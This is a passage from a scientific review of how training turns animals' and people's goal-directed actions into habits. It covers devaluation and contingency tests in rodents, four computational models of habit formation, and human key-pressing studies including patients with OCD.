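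Giving animals a choice between actions does not always keep their behavior goal-directed. Bar Or and Klavir (2021), in *The differential effects of the amount of training on sensitivity*, overtrained mice on two levers with two rewards and then devalued one reward. The mice kept performing the well-practiced action even when it produced something noxious. They changed their licking and checking immediately, so they had noticed the change in the reward. The mice trained on an interval schedule that became habitual after 14 days had also learned to press two levers for two kinds of pellet.

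Drug rewards may be another exception. In *Habitual Preference for the Nondrug Reward in a Drug Choice Setting*, rats could press one lever for cocaine or another for saccharin, a sweetener. They preferred saccharin, and still did after drinking their fill or after illness had given them an aversion to it. In *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling*, rats that had pressed for alcohol for eight weeks were insensitive to its devaluation, but a drug that blocked fast excitatory signals in their dorsolateral striatum made them sensitive again. In both experiments, the effect of practice is hard to separate from the effect of cocaine or alcohol. The saccharin result is more surprising because the habit was for the reward that wasn't a drug.

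### Predictable rewards and cues

Most experiments on habit leave a rat alone with a lever for half an hour or more. A person's habits more often follow a cue, as when someone lights a cigarette after a meal. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, reviews experiments from his laboratory in which a tone signaled when pressing could earn a pellet. The tone lasted 30 seconds, and a pellet became available about every 30 seconds while it played. Rats soon pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most about ten times a minute when it was off.

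Bouton and his colleagues studied rats whose pressing was controlled by a short tone. They devalued the pellets after 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and the rats pressed less in every case, so they had not formed a habit. By the 66th session, the rats had made roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times the number (about 360) after which rats trained without a tone had formed habits in the same laboratory.

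The researchers then lengthened the tone to eight minutes, and overtrained rats formed a habit. The longer tone allowed longer bouts of pressing, but it also made the reward certain, because a rat always earned at least one pellet before the tone ended. With a 30-second tone, the pellet often became available too late, and about half the tones ended without one.

To find out which change mattered, Bouton's group went back to the 30-second tone. Some rats could earn a pellet in every tone and others in only half of them, but both groups made the same total number of rewarded presses. The rats whose reward was certain formed a habit, while the others remained goal-directed. The researchers found the same difference with a 6-second tone and a schedule about ten times as generous. Bouton proposes that animals stop attending to an action once its reward becomes predictable. Whether or not he is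 right, the result is clear evidence that equal practice can make some animals habitual and leave others goal-directed.

The kind of cue also matters. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes experiments in which rats waited for a lever to slide into the box, then pressed it five times for sugar solution or a grain pellet. The lever withdrew as the reward arrived. The rats became insensitive to devaluation, although the procedure used a ratio schedule. Bouton and his colleagues repeated the procedure with one group cued by lever insertion and another cued by a tone. Both groups were goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after longer training. Making the reward uncertain kept the tone group goal-directed but not the lever group. The researchers do not fully understand why, but a lever sliding into view may be harder to ignore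 than a tone.

### Reward rate and the number of rewards

A rich schedule usually gives an animal more rewards than a lean one in the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the rate or the number of rewards produces a habit. Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, tried to separate the two in three experiments with 24 rats each. The rats had two levers, presented one at a time in alternation throughout each of 15 daily sessions. On the rich schedule, a reward became available about every 15 seconds. The lean schedule started at the same rate and then slowed to one reward about every 90 seconds.

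In the first experiment, every lever presentation lasted five minutes. One lever earned pellets and the other a sugar solution. Rats on the rich schedule collected about 1,400 rewards, or 700 per lever, and rats on the lean schedule collected about 470, or 235 per lever. After the researchers paired one food with illness, the lean-schedule rats pressed the lever for that food less than the other lever, while the rich-schedule rats showed no significant difference between levers. When rewards returned, both groups avoided the lever for the devalued food, so the rich-schedule rats had learned to dislike that food.

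Hu and colleagues then swapped the reward totals by shortening lever presentations on the rich schedule to about one minute and lengthening those on the lean schedule to about 24 minutes. Rats on the rich schedule now collected 470 rewards and rats on the lean schedule 1,400, and both groups were sensitive to devaluation. The lean-schedule rats were still goal-directed after 700 rewards per lever, the number that had left the rich-schedule rats apparently habitual in the initial experiment.

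The contrast is informative, but the evidence for it is limited. In the initial experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in their sensitivity to devaluation (p = 0.09). The researchers relied on planned comparisons within each group, but a significant effect in one group and not in the other is weak evidence that the groups differ.

In their remaining experiment, Hu and colleagues trained each rat on both schedules, with the same pellets for both levers. The rats earned 235 pellets on the rich lever and 700 on the lean lever. Devaluation reduced pressing on both levers, but rats that had learned to refuse the pellets kept up a larger share of their usual pressing on the rich lever. Hu and colleagues attribute this continued pressing to habit and suggest that frequent rewards strengthen both habits and goal-directed control. This is possible, but rats that still liked the pellets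 also kept up more of their usual pressing on the rich lever when pellets stopped. Behavior that has earned frequent rewards generally withstands disruption better, so the greater persistence on the rich lever may not be specific to devaluation.

According to Hu and colleagues, an earlier study found that extensive training with two levers preserved sensitivity only if the levers earned different foods. Their own rats stayed sensitive even though both levers earned the same food, perhaps because the levers worked on different schedules and were easy to tell apart. The experiments used only male rats, and Hu and colleagues cite evidence that females form habits faster under the same training.

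### Habits that turn back into actions

Whether a response is goal-directed or habitual can change after training ends, which makes a count of rewarded presses even less informative. Bouton describes rats that had practiced pressing until devaluation no longer affected it. A single session in which the lever earned sucrose instead of grain, or the reverse, made their pressing sensitive to devaluation again. In another experiment, eating an unrelated kind of pellet in the home cage for 30 minutes just before the test had the same effect.

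Moving the animal to a different box can also undo a habit. Rats that had formed a habit in one box acted in a goal-directed way in a box with a different smell, look and feel, while rats that were goal-directed in the original box stayed goal-directed in the new one. In experiments where rats practiced a second response in another box, the original response became goal-directed again. Free pellets in the other box during the last days of training were enough to produce this effect, without a second response.

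This last finding complicates contingency degradation tests, because the free pellets in those tests are also unexpected and might restore goal-directed control in an animal that was pressing from habit when the test began. Bouton's rats received their free pellets in a different box, where they couldn't learn anything about the lever, and the researchers then tested them by devaluation. Free pellets given while the lever still works may not have the same effect. If they do, contingency degradation would underestimate how many animals had formed habits, and a decline in pressing after long training would not show that the animal was still goal-directed when the test began.

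### What the studies add up to

The table lists the experiments by type of test. "Sensitive" means that the animals responded less when the outcome lost value or no longer depended on the action. "Up to" marks numbers of rewards estimated from the schedule.

| Study | Animals and schedule | Amount of training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams (1982) | Rats, every press rewarded | 100 or 500 rewarded presses | Devaluation | Sensitive at 100, insensitive at 500 |
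| Dickinson and colleagues (1995) | Rats, one lever | Moderate or extended | Devaluation by reduced hunger | Resistant after extended training, sensitive again after more experience of the food |
| Colwill and Rescorla (1985) | Rats, two responses for two foods | Extensive | Devaluation | Sensitive |
| Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) | Rats, ratio or interval | Matched rewards | Devaluation | Ratio sensitive, interval insensitive |
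| Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) | Rats, interval | Extensive | Devaluation | Sensitive with two levers, insensitive with one |
| Garr and colleagues (2021) | Rats, ratio | Extended | Devaluation | Sensitive, apparently more so with training |
| Garr and colleagues (2019) | Rats, 15-second or 45-second interval | Moderate or extended | Devaluation | 45-second rats insensitive at first, sensitive later |
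| Iguchi and colleagues | Rats, 60-second interval | 2, 8, 16 or 31 sessions (up to about 60, 240, 480 or 930 pellets) | Devaluation | Sensitive only at 16 sessions |
| *The Effect of Ratio and Interval Training on Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer in Mice* | Mice, ratio or interval, two levers | 14 sessions | Devaluation | Ratio sensitive, interval insensitive |
| Bar Or and Klavir | Mice, two levers for two rewards | Overtraining | Devaluation | Insensitive |
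| *Habitual responding for alcohol depends upon both AMPA and D2 receptor signaling* | Rats, alcohol | 8 weeks | Devaluation | Insensitive |
| Bouton, no cue | Rats, interval | About 360 rewarded presses | Devaluation | Insensitive |
| Bouton, 30-second tone | Rats, 30-second interval | 4, 22 or 66 sessions (about 1,054 rewarded presses at 66) | Devaluation | Sensitive throughout |
| Bouton, certain or uncertain reward | Rats, 30-second tone | Equal numbers of rewarded presses | Devaluation | Insensitive if every tone paid, sensitive if half did |
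| Hu and colleagues, rich schedule | Rats, 15-second interval, two alternating levers | 235 or 700 rewards per lever | Devaluation | Sensitive at 235, insensitive at 700 |
| Hu and colleagues, lean schedule | Rats, 90-second interval, two alternating levers | 235 or 700 rewards per lever | Devaluation | Sensitive at both |
| Dickinson, Squire, Varga and Smith (1998) | Rats, one lever | Short or long | Reversed contingency | Less sensitive after long training |
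| Manusky and colleagues | Mice, 30-second interval | 2 or 7 sessions | Devaluation and reversed contingency | Sensitive to both at 2, insensitive to both at 7 |
| Pitts and colleagues (2018) | Mice, interval | 4 additional sessions | Matched-rate degradation | Sensitive before, insensitive after |
| *Updating of action–outcome associations* | Rats, 1-in-20 ratio | About 11 sessions | Free outcomes regardless of pressing | Sensitive by the third session |
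| Dieterich and colleagues | Mice, 1-in-20 ratio, two levers | Extended | Pellets disconnected from one lever | Sensitive |

No number of rewarded presses separates the sensitive rows from the insensitive ones. Rats given 700 rewards per lever were sensitive in some rows and insensitive in others, and the rats with the largest count in the table were goal-directed. Habits are most likely when an animal repeats a single response for a single outcome, on an interval schedule, in one place, and the reward reliably follows each cue. Ratio schedules, uncertain rewards and a choice between responses all make a habit less likely, though each has exceptions.

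The five studies that changed the contingency fit this pattern, since the mice trained on interval schedules became insensitive and the animals trained on ratio schedules did not. But five studies is a small number, and the ratio studies had no briefly trained group for comparison. Finding out whether practice has made a response habitual therefore requires testing it at more than one stage of training, including one early enough to show that the animal once knew what its action caused.

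## Models of why training reduces sensitivity

The number of rewarded presses does not predict when a rat will become insensitive, so something else about practice must matter. Four computational models differ in which factor they use: how much the animal's response rate varies, how reliable its estimates of reward are, how often it has repeated the action, or how large the penalty is for departing from a default. All four can produce insensitivity after long training, but they make different predictions about how free outcomes affect an overtrained animal.

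### Response rates that stop varying

Perez and Dickinson start from the *feedback function* of a schedule, which gives the rate of outcomes an animal earns at each rate of responding. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, the function for a ratio schedule is

Y = nB

where n is the chance that a press earns a pellet. For an interval schedule, a widely accepted form is

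Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. With t = 0.5 minutes and a = 1, a rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute goes from 1.82 pellets a minute to 1.90, and no amount of pressing can bring it more than 2.

Perez and Dickinson propose that goal-directed control depends on the correlation between response rate and outcome rate that the animal has recently experienced. In their simulations, the animal's memory holds 20 samples of 20 seconds each, and every 20 seconds a new sample replaces the oldest. The animal then computes an ordinary correlation coefficient from the number of presses, b, and the number of pellets, y, in each sample:

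r = cov(b, y) / (s_b × s_y)

Here cov is the covariance, and s_b and s_y are the standard deviations.

Suppose a rat remembers its presses and pellets from the last four 20-second samples, and a pellet becomes available about every 40 seconds. When the rat is new to the task, it rests for two samples and then makes 8 and 12 presses, collecting 0, 0, 1 and 1 pellets. The correlation between presses and pellets is 0.96. After weeks of practice, it makes 14, 15, 14 and 15 presses and collects 1, 0, 0 and 1 pellets. It still earns two pellets, but the correlation is now zero, because its pressing hardly varies and the pellets come when the schedule allows.

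Steady pressing also weakens the correlation on a ratio schedule, where faster pressing really does earn more. Chance makes the number of pellets vary from sample to sample even when the number of presses doesn't. If a rat makes b̄ presses per sample on average, with standard deviation s, the expected correlation is roughly

n·s / √(n²s² + n(1 − n)b̄)

With n = 0.05 and ten presses per sample, this gives 0.40 when s is 6 and 0.07 when s is 1. The simulated rats can press at most once a second, so their samples become more alike as they approach that limit.

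The goal-directed strength g for the next 20 seconds is a weighted average of the latest correlation and the average of earlier ones. The habit strength h depends only on what follows each press. A rewarded press raises h by α₊ × [1 − (h + g)], and an unrewarded press lowers it by α₋ × (h + g). The learning rate α₊ is larger than α₋, because otherwise the many unrewarded presses on a typical schedule would wipe out the habit. The two strengths add to give the probability of pressing:

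p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(I·g + h − C)))

The constants τ and C set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. I is 1 when the animal wants the outcome and 0 after complete devaluation, so devaluation removes g from the sum and leaves h. Perez and Dickinson add the two strengths because, in the 1983 comparison of schedules, ratio-trained rats pressed about as much as interval-trained rats after devaluation. It was as if the ratio-trained rats had lost one component and kept another that both groups shared.

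When Perez and Dickinson simulated that experiment, g reached about 0.4 by the third session on the ratio schedule and stayed near zero on the interval schedule. With further training, h grew, pressing became faster and steadier, and g declined. The model also explains why choice protects goal-directed control. Kosaki and Dickinson's rats switched levers about every ten seconds, so for each lever their memory always contained some stretches with presses and pellets and others with neither. A fixed interval between pellets makes animals pause after each one and then speed up, which maintains the correlation between presses and pellets. A 2010 experiment by DeRusso and colleagues fits this account, since animals stayed sensitive after extended training on a fixed interval but not on a random one.

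#### What free pellets should do

Perez and Dickinson also simulated free pellets, following Balleine and Dickinson's 1998 experiment. The chance of a pellet was the usual 0.05 with or without a press. Like the rats, the simulated animals pressed less when the free food matched the earned food. However, the simulation used only the goal-directed half of the model and did not compare short and long training.

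The equations suggest that, after short training, pressing in the full model would fall quickly at first and then more slowly. At that stage g is large, and free pellets bring the current correlation down to around zero within 400 seconds, the time it takes to refill the memory. The slower fall comes as the average of past correlations declines. After long training, g is already small, so free pellets can reduce it only a little.

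The habit equation has a less obvious consequence. If a press earns a pellet with probability q, the gains and losses in h balance when

h + g = α₊q / (α₊q + α₋(1 − q))

With q = 0.05 and α₊ ten times α₋, g + h settles at about 0.34, whatever the value of g. Adding free pellets leaves q unchanged as long as presses still earn pellets, so when g falls, h should slowly rise to replace it. A briefly trained rat's pressing should therefore dip and then recover. Hammond's rats did not keep up their pressing under zero contingency, which counts against this prediction. But habit may grow too slowly for the recovery to show, and eating the extra rewards also takes time away from the lever.

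In extinction, by contrast, memory contains no pellets, so the correlation is undefined and g keeps its last value. Pressing stops only when h becomes negative and cancels g. Goal-directed knowledge should therefore survive extinction, and Robert Rescorla found in 1993 that devaluation reduced an extinguished response as much as one that had not been extinguished. After free pellets, which do lower g, devaluation should have no effect. Perez and Dickinson knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction.

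#### Evidence against the correlation model

The experiments by Garr and colleagues, in which practice seemed to strengthen goal-directed control, are the hardest for this model to explain. Perez and Dickinson argue that the schedule and amount of training matter only through their effect on the local correlation, so rats that kept pressing irregularly could remain goal-directed. Testing this would require measuring how much each rat's pressing varies and checking whether that predicts its sensitivity. Without that measurement, the model can accommodate almost any effect of training.

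The model also predicts that rats on ratio and interval schedules end up pressing at the same rate, since h + g settles at the same value for both. But rats on ratio schedules keep pressing faster. Perez and Dickinson reply that interval schedules reward pauses, because a pellet is more likely to be ready after a long wait, and that their habit equation ignores this. Experimenters can remove the advantage of pausing with a modified interval schedule. Two studies of rats found no lasting difference in pressing rate between this schedule and a ratio schedule, but one study of rats and one of people found a lasting difference. Perez and Dickinson accept that difference as an anomaly.

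### Planning and stored values

The second model explains the change by the reliability of two ways of estimating what an action is worth. In 2005, Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, described one system that plans and another that looks up stored, or *cached*, values. The planning system learns which situation follows each action and works out the value of an action by looking ahead. The value Q of action a in situation s is

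Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × max Q(s′, a′)

T is the probability that the action leads to situation s′, the sum covers all the situations that might follow, and "max" means that the animal then takes the best action available. At the end of a sequence, Q is the probability of reward there. If a press drops a pellet half the time, and going to the tray then always secures it, a press is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the pellet loses its value, the calculation immediately gives 0. The caching system stores the 0.5 without any record of the pellet, so its estimate stays at 0.5 until the animal presses again and experiences the bad result.

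The planning and cached-value systems both start with uncertain estimates that become more certain with experience. In the model by Daw and colleagues, each system keeps a probability distribution over Q rather than a single number, and the model takes the value from whichever distribution has the smaller variance. Planning uses each experience more efficiently, because a new fact about one step immediately changes the value of every earlier step. But looking ahead introduces errors, which accumulate with each step of the search. Cached values are free of these errors but take longer to learn.

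Suppose, using invented numbers, that practice reduces the variance due to limited experience to 0.005 for planning and 0.010 for cached values, and that each step of planning adds 0.004. A visit to the tray is one step from food, so planning has a variance of 0.009, lower than that of the cached value, and controls the action. A lever press is two steps from food, so planning has a variance of 0.013 and the cached value controls the action. Early in training, the variance due to limited experience might be 0.03 for planning and 0.06 for cached values, so planning controls both actions.

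In simulations by Daw and colleagues, control of the lever press passed from planning to cached values over 100 rewarded trials, while visits to the tray remained under planning. When they simulated two actions that earned two different foods, planning kept control of both. Data for each action stayed scarce because the simulated animal spread its experience over more actions and gave less weight to old experience, since the task might have changed. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that there is limited evidence that real rats' tray visits remain sensitive after long training.

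#### Free pellets under the two systems

Daw and colleagues simulated devaluation but not free outcomes. After short training, when planning controls behavior, a simulated rat that receives free pellets should soon learn that waiting brings food as often as pressing. Its choices depend only on the probability of getting food, so it would press about half the time. The model would need a penalty for effort to make the rat stop pressing.

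After long training, the cached value of pressing would not fall, because presses still earn food as before. The cached value of waiting would have to rise to match it, and an overtrained rat that rarely waits would have few chances to learn this. The model therefore predicts slow adjustment rather than permanent insensitivity. Adjustment could even be quick, because Daw and colleagues think unexpected changes in the rewards for actions should favor planning, which does better when relevant experience is scarce. That would fit Bouton's finding that surprising food can turn a habit back into a goal-directed action.

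Daw and colleagues also use the model to give a different explanation of why some overtrained rats needed extra experience of a food while less hungry. They suggest that tasting the food made the planning system more certain, so that planning regained control. They predict that animals with a damaged caching system would not need the extra tasting.

Perez and Dickinson object that in models of this kind the value of an action depends on the probability of reward. Dickinson's group matched that probability between schedules in 1983, so reward probability cannot explain why only the ratio rats were sensitive to devaluation. Niv and colleagues' extension of the theory explains why animals respond more slowly on interval schedules, by weighing extra food against extra effort. But it uses only cached values, so it does not explain the difference in sensitivity.

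The pressing that remained after devaluation in rats trained on ratio schedules also suggests that two influences add together, whereas in Daw and colleagues' model a single system decides each value. They note that averaging the two systems' values, weighted by certainty, would also work. That would answer this objection but not the one about schedules. The model also doesn't easily explain rats that become sensitive only with more training, because planning was the more certain system early in every simulation.

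### Repetition without reward

In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose that repetition builds habits, whereas in the previous two models reward does. In their model, an animal strengthens an action simply by performing it, whatever the outcome. They argue that this is closer to the traditional idea of a habit as a stimulus-response link. A separate goal-directed process still learns what each action earns. Reward contributes to habits indirectly, by leading the animal to repeat an action often enough for a habit to form.

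A simple rule of this type moves the strength H of an action a small fraction α of the way toward 1 each time the animal performs it, and the same fraction of the way toward 0 each time it does something else:

H ← H + α(1 − H) after the action

H ← H − αH after any other action

With α = 0.01, 50 presses in a row raise H from 0 to about 0.4, and 500 raise it above 0.99. If the animal settles into pressing on a fixed share of occasions, H approaches that share.

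Pellets do not appear in this rule, so adding free ones cannot weaken the habit directly. After short training, the goal-directed process should reduce pressing as it learns that pressing no longer affects pellet delivery, and the habit should then weaken because the animal presses less. After long training, the habit causes presses and each press maintains the habit. The habit can fade only if the goal-directed process overrides it often enough to break this cycle. Pressing should therefore persist for a long time, and whether presses still earn pellets should make little difference to the habit.

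Miller and colleagues report that their model reproduces insensitivity to devaluation and to contingency degradation. It also reproduces *perseveration*, the tendency of animals and people to repeat a recent choice regardless of its outcome. A model that builds habits from reward alone would not be expected to produce perseveration.

An experiment with people supports the idea that repetition itself builds habits. In *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) varied how often volunteers made a response independently of its value. Responses chosen more often in training became stronger habits at test, and this measure of habit had little relation to measures based on value. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) also point to a report that dopamine in a rear part of the striatum signals the difference between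 the action an animal took and the action its situation predicted. A learning rule based on repetition needs this signal.

The effect of reward schedules is hard to explain if repetition is the only cause of habits. Rats on ratio schedules press faster than rats on interval schedules, so they repeat the action more often, but they are the ones that stay goal-directed. Miller and colleagues say their model reproduces the effect of schedules on how fast habits form. Perez and Dickinson reply that it does so only by adding arbitrary assumptions. Bouton also found that habits are promoted when rewards are certain. Repetition could explain this only if the rats with certain rewards made many more presses in total.

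### Paying to depart from a default

Moskovitz and colleagues tried to explain why an animal or a machine should have two systems at all. Their answer is that simple behavior carries over better to new tasks. They built an agent from two neural networks that receive the same information. The control network chooses the actions, and its pattern of choices is called π. The default network learns to predict those choices, and its pattern is called π₀. Training maximizes

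E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward, L(π₀) measures how complex the default is, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the control network departs from it. The constant λ sets the weight of the two L penalties.

Training thus penalizes the agent for a complicated default and for departing from that default. Early in training, the default network doesn't strongly favor any action, so the control network can follow the rewards with little penalty. As training continues, the default network copies the rewarded action, and the penalty for departing from that action grows large. In navigation tests, an agent trained with both penalties learned to reach new goals sooner than one trained without them.

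#### The simulated lever

Moskovitz and colleagues simulated overtraining with an agent that had two actions. Pressing a lever gave a reward of 1 half the time and nothing otherwise, and "leisure" always gave 0.1. The agent trained for between 100 and 2,000 trials, in steps of 100. It then had 750 trials under changed rules, after which they measured how likely it was to press. The longer it had trained, the longer it went on pressing. Removing the default network weakened this effect, and Moskovitz and colleagues compare the removal to inactivating the dorsolateral striatum in rats.

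Moskovitz and colleagues describe the changed phase as contingency degradation, in which rewards arrive regardless of the action. In their methods, however, the lever stops producing reward and leisure still yields 0.1, with no free reward added. This is extinction with a small reward for doing something else, so it removes the contiguity between pressing and reward as well as the contingency. In a second version, which resembles a reversed contingency, the lever yields nothing and leisure yields 0.1 half the time and 1.1 the other half. Moskovitz and colleagues took the task from Miller and colleagues, whose simulation also showed that pressing persisted longer without reward after longer training.

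The size of the effect follows from the cost of departing from the default. The agent measures departure by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and gives it a weight of 0.1. For a single choice with a fixed default, the best policy has an exact form:

odds of pressing = default odds × e^((reward for pressing − reward for leisure) / 0.1)

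When the lever stops producing reward, the difference in reward is −0.1, so the odds of pressing shrink by a factor of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The agent's best choice is then to press 27 percent of the time if its default is still 50 percent, but 97 percent of the time if long training has raised the default to 99 percent. As the default gradually follows the control network, the odds can shrink by the same factor again, but getting from 99 percent to an even chance takes between four and five such rounds. In the reversed version, leisure yields an average reward of 0.6 and the factor is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. Once the agent has discovered this, it should press only about 20 percent of the time, even with a default of 99 percent.

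#### What real free rewards would change

A true free-outcome test of this agent would keep rewarding presses with 1 half the time and add the same chance of a free 1 to leisure. Pressing would then yield 0.5 on average and leisure 0.6. The difference is again −0.1, so the formula gives the same odds as in the published simulation, but learning would probably be slower. In the published version, pressing yields nothing where it used to yield 0.5 on average, which is easy to detect. With free rewards, pressing yields what it always did, and the agent has to choose leisure repeatedly to detect a difference of 0.1 between rewards that vary by a whole point. An agent with a strong default for pressing would rarely do so. Free rewards should therefore make the effect of long training larger than in the published curve, and some of the persistence would come from lack of exploration rather than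 from the penalty for departing from the default.

The simulated lever has a fixed chance of delivering a reward, which makes it a ratio schedule. Rats on ratio schedules tended to stay sensitive after long training, so the simulation produces rigidity where animals often do not show it. Moskovitz and colleagues aim to reproduce qualitative patterns across several fields of psychology and do not fit data from rats, so this mismatch is more a gap in the evidence than a refutation. They also answer the more general objection that an agent built to adapt to new tasks should not become rigid. They say that a simple default helps on average, and that a change of rules after long training is an unusually unfavorable case.

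### Experiments that could separate the models

The table gives each model's predictions for the same three tests. Most are derived from the model's equations, because few simulations have included free outcomes after different amounts of training.

| Model | Free outcomes after short training | Free outcomes after long training | Presses stop paying after long training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and Dickinson | Pressing falls, then may recover as habit grows | Little change | Pressing falls as the habit goes unrewarded |
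| Daw and colleagues | Pressing soon falls to indifference | Slow fall, faster if planning regains control | The cached value of pressing falls with each unrewarded press |
| Miller and colleagues | Pressing falls, and the habit weakens with it | Long persistence | Long persistence, since the habit ignores reward |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | Pressing falls | Long persistence, partly from lack of exploration | Persistence that lengthens with training |

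An experimenter could test whether repetition alone maintains a habit by overtraining two groups of rats in the same way. Both groups would then get pellets at the same rate regardless of pressing, but presses would still produce pellets in only one group. Perez and Dickinson's model predicts that this group should keep pressing for much longer. If repetition alone maintains the habit, the groups should differ only as much as their goal-directed control differs, which should be little after long training. None of the five contingency experiments in the previous section made this comparison.

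## Contingency tests in people

Unlike rats, people can report what they think their actions cause, so an experimenter who changes a contingency can check whether a volunteer who keeps responding has noticed the change. This should make people good subjects for studying how practice turns actions into habits. Experimenters have easily shown that people adjust to a new contingency, but they have so far struggled to show that long training stops them from adjusting.

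### Pressing a key for money

People learn what an action causes from occasions when the action and its outcome occur together and from occasions when one occurs without the other. Liljeholm, Tricomi and colleagues (2011) write in *Neural Correlates of Instrumental Contingency Learning* that considerable research on rats and humans supports this idea. For example, in experiments by Wasserman and two colleagues (1983) and by Shanks and Dickinson (1991), people changed how often they responded when the contingency changed.

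Vaghi and colleagues used their space-bar task to compare 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 27 healthy volunteers. People with OCD feel compelled to repeat certain actions, often while recognizing that the actions are excessive. Participants completed 12 two-minute blocks with different contingencies, and pressing cost nothing. After each block, they rated the effect of pressing on a scale from −100 (it always prevented payment) to 100 (it always caused payment). The table gives average results for five of the blocks. The press rate is the share of one-second slots in which a participant pressed.

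| Chance of payment with a press | Chance without a press | ΔP | Press rate, healthy volunteers | Press rate, patients | Rating, healthy volunteers | Rating, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 56 | 54 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 22 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.29 | 0.32 | −13 | −9 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.20 | 0.21 | −55 | −33 |

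In the top three rows, a press is equally likely to earn a payment, and only how often free payments arrive differs. The healthy volunteers still pressed less than half as often when ΔP was zero as when it was 0.6. Hammond's rats had slowed down similarly.

The volunteers' judgments were good but not perfect. In three of the blocks, pressing made no difference, and payments arrived in 0, 30 and 60 percent of the slots, respectively. The healthy volunteers rated the effect of pressing in these blocks at −15, 0 and 10, so frequent payments made them feel slightly more in control.

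### Patients who know and keep pressing

The patients with OCD also pressed less as the contingency weakened, but they cut back less than the healthy volunteers. They pressed significantly more than the volunteers at a ΔP of 0.3 and somewhat more at zero, although the difference at zero was not statistically significant. The two groups' ratings did not differ significantly, so the patients appeared to know what their presses did.

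To measure how much each person adjusted, Vaghi and colleagues calculated a *response ratio*:

response ratio = responses before the change / (responses before + responses after)

A person who presses equally often before and after the change scores 0.5, one who presses half as often afterwards scores 0.67, and one who stops completely scores 1. When ΔP fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the average press rates give a ratio of about 0.62 for the healthy volunteers and 0.51 for the patients. Twelve of the 27 patients scored 0.5 or lower, compared with two of the 27 volunteers. However, the patients' scores were unrelated to the severity of their symptoms.

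Vaghi and colleagues interpret the extra pressing as a sign of strong habits and weak goal-directed control. But at a ΔP of 0.3, pressing still earned more money than waiting, so the patients had a good reason to continue. Their pressing at a ΔP of zero is harder to justify. When asked, all 27 volunteers and all 22 patients with available data recognized that pressing made no difference, but ten of these patients and one volunteer said they had kept pressing anyway.

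Only two of the 22 patients said they couldn't stop or were in the habit of pressing. Three said they were checking whether the rewards had changed, and three pressed just in case the money stopped. One patient said pressing was entertaining and cost nothing. People can invent reasons for what they have done, so these answers don't rule out habit, but most describe a choice.

*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* also reported a gap between knowledge and action in OCD. Participants made predictions in an environment that sometimes changed unexpectedly. The patients' confidence followed the changes as accurately as healthy participants' confidence did, but the patients' actions mostly did not follow them. Strong habits could produce this gap, but so could difficulty putting knowledge to use.

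### Three days of practice

If the contingency test measures habit, longer training should make healthy people less sensitive to contingency degradation. Vaghi and colleagues found no such effect of repetition, but their session was short and the contingencies kept changing. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction directly in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, which reports three preregistered experiments with university students.

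Experiment 1 had 50 participants in the final analysis. Each block showed a circle, a square or a triangle, and each shape had its own response key. During training, each second in which a participant pressed the key had a 0.6 chance of bringing coins, and seconds without a press never brought any. The instructions stated that coins could arrive without a press, but participants did not know when the contingency would change.

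One shape, the overtrained cue, appeared in 24 two-minute training blocks over three consecutive days. Another, the standard cue, appeared in six. A third, the filler, had two training blocks and two test blocks on the first day, to check that people could adjust after brief training. I estimate from press rates that people had earned roughly 1,500 rewards with the overtrained response before its test, and roughly 300 with the standard response. Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation after 500 rewarded presses.

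On the third day, the participants had two test blocks for each of the other cues. The chance of coins after a press remained 0.6, but the chance without a press rose to 0.9, so ΔP dropped from 0.6 to −0.3. A participant who pressed constantly out of habit would earn about 72 rewards per block, a third fewer than the roughly 108 for not pressing at all.

The participants adjusted well. They pressed the overtrained key in 90 percent of the seconds during training and 38 percent during the test. These averages give a response ratio of

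0.90 / (0.90 + 0.38) ≈ 0.70

The standard key had press rates of 0.88 and 0.36, and a ratio of about 0.71. Molinero and colleagues calculated a ratio for each person, using the last two training blocks as the baseline, so their averages can differ slightly from these figures. At the average test rates, a participant would lose less than one reward per block because of the difference between the two keys.

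The table gives the results of all three experiments. The effect size, d_z, is the average difference between the two cues divided by the standard deviation of that difference, and a positive value means that people were less sensitive after overtraining. The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if overtraining has no effect than if it reduces sensitivity.

| Experiment | Participants | Press rate in training (standard, overtrained) | Press rate in test (standard, overtrained) | d_z | Bayes factor for no effect |
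|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.36, 0.38 | −0.01 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 57 | 0.88, 0.92 | 0.63, 0.62 | 0.02 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 147 | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.38, 0.40 | 0.11 | 2.6 |

Overtraining made almost no difference in any of the experiments, but the reversal had a large effect on pressing for the standard cue (d_z = 1.46, 0.79 and 1.35).

#### Looking only at the first test

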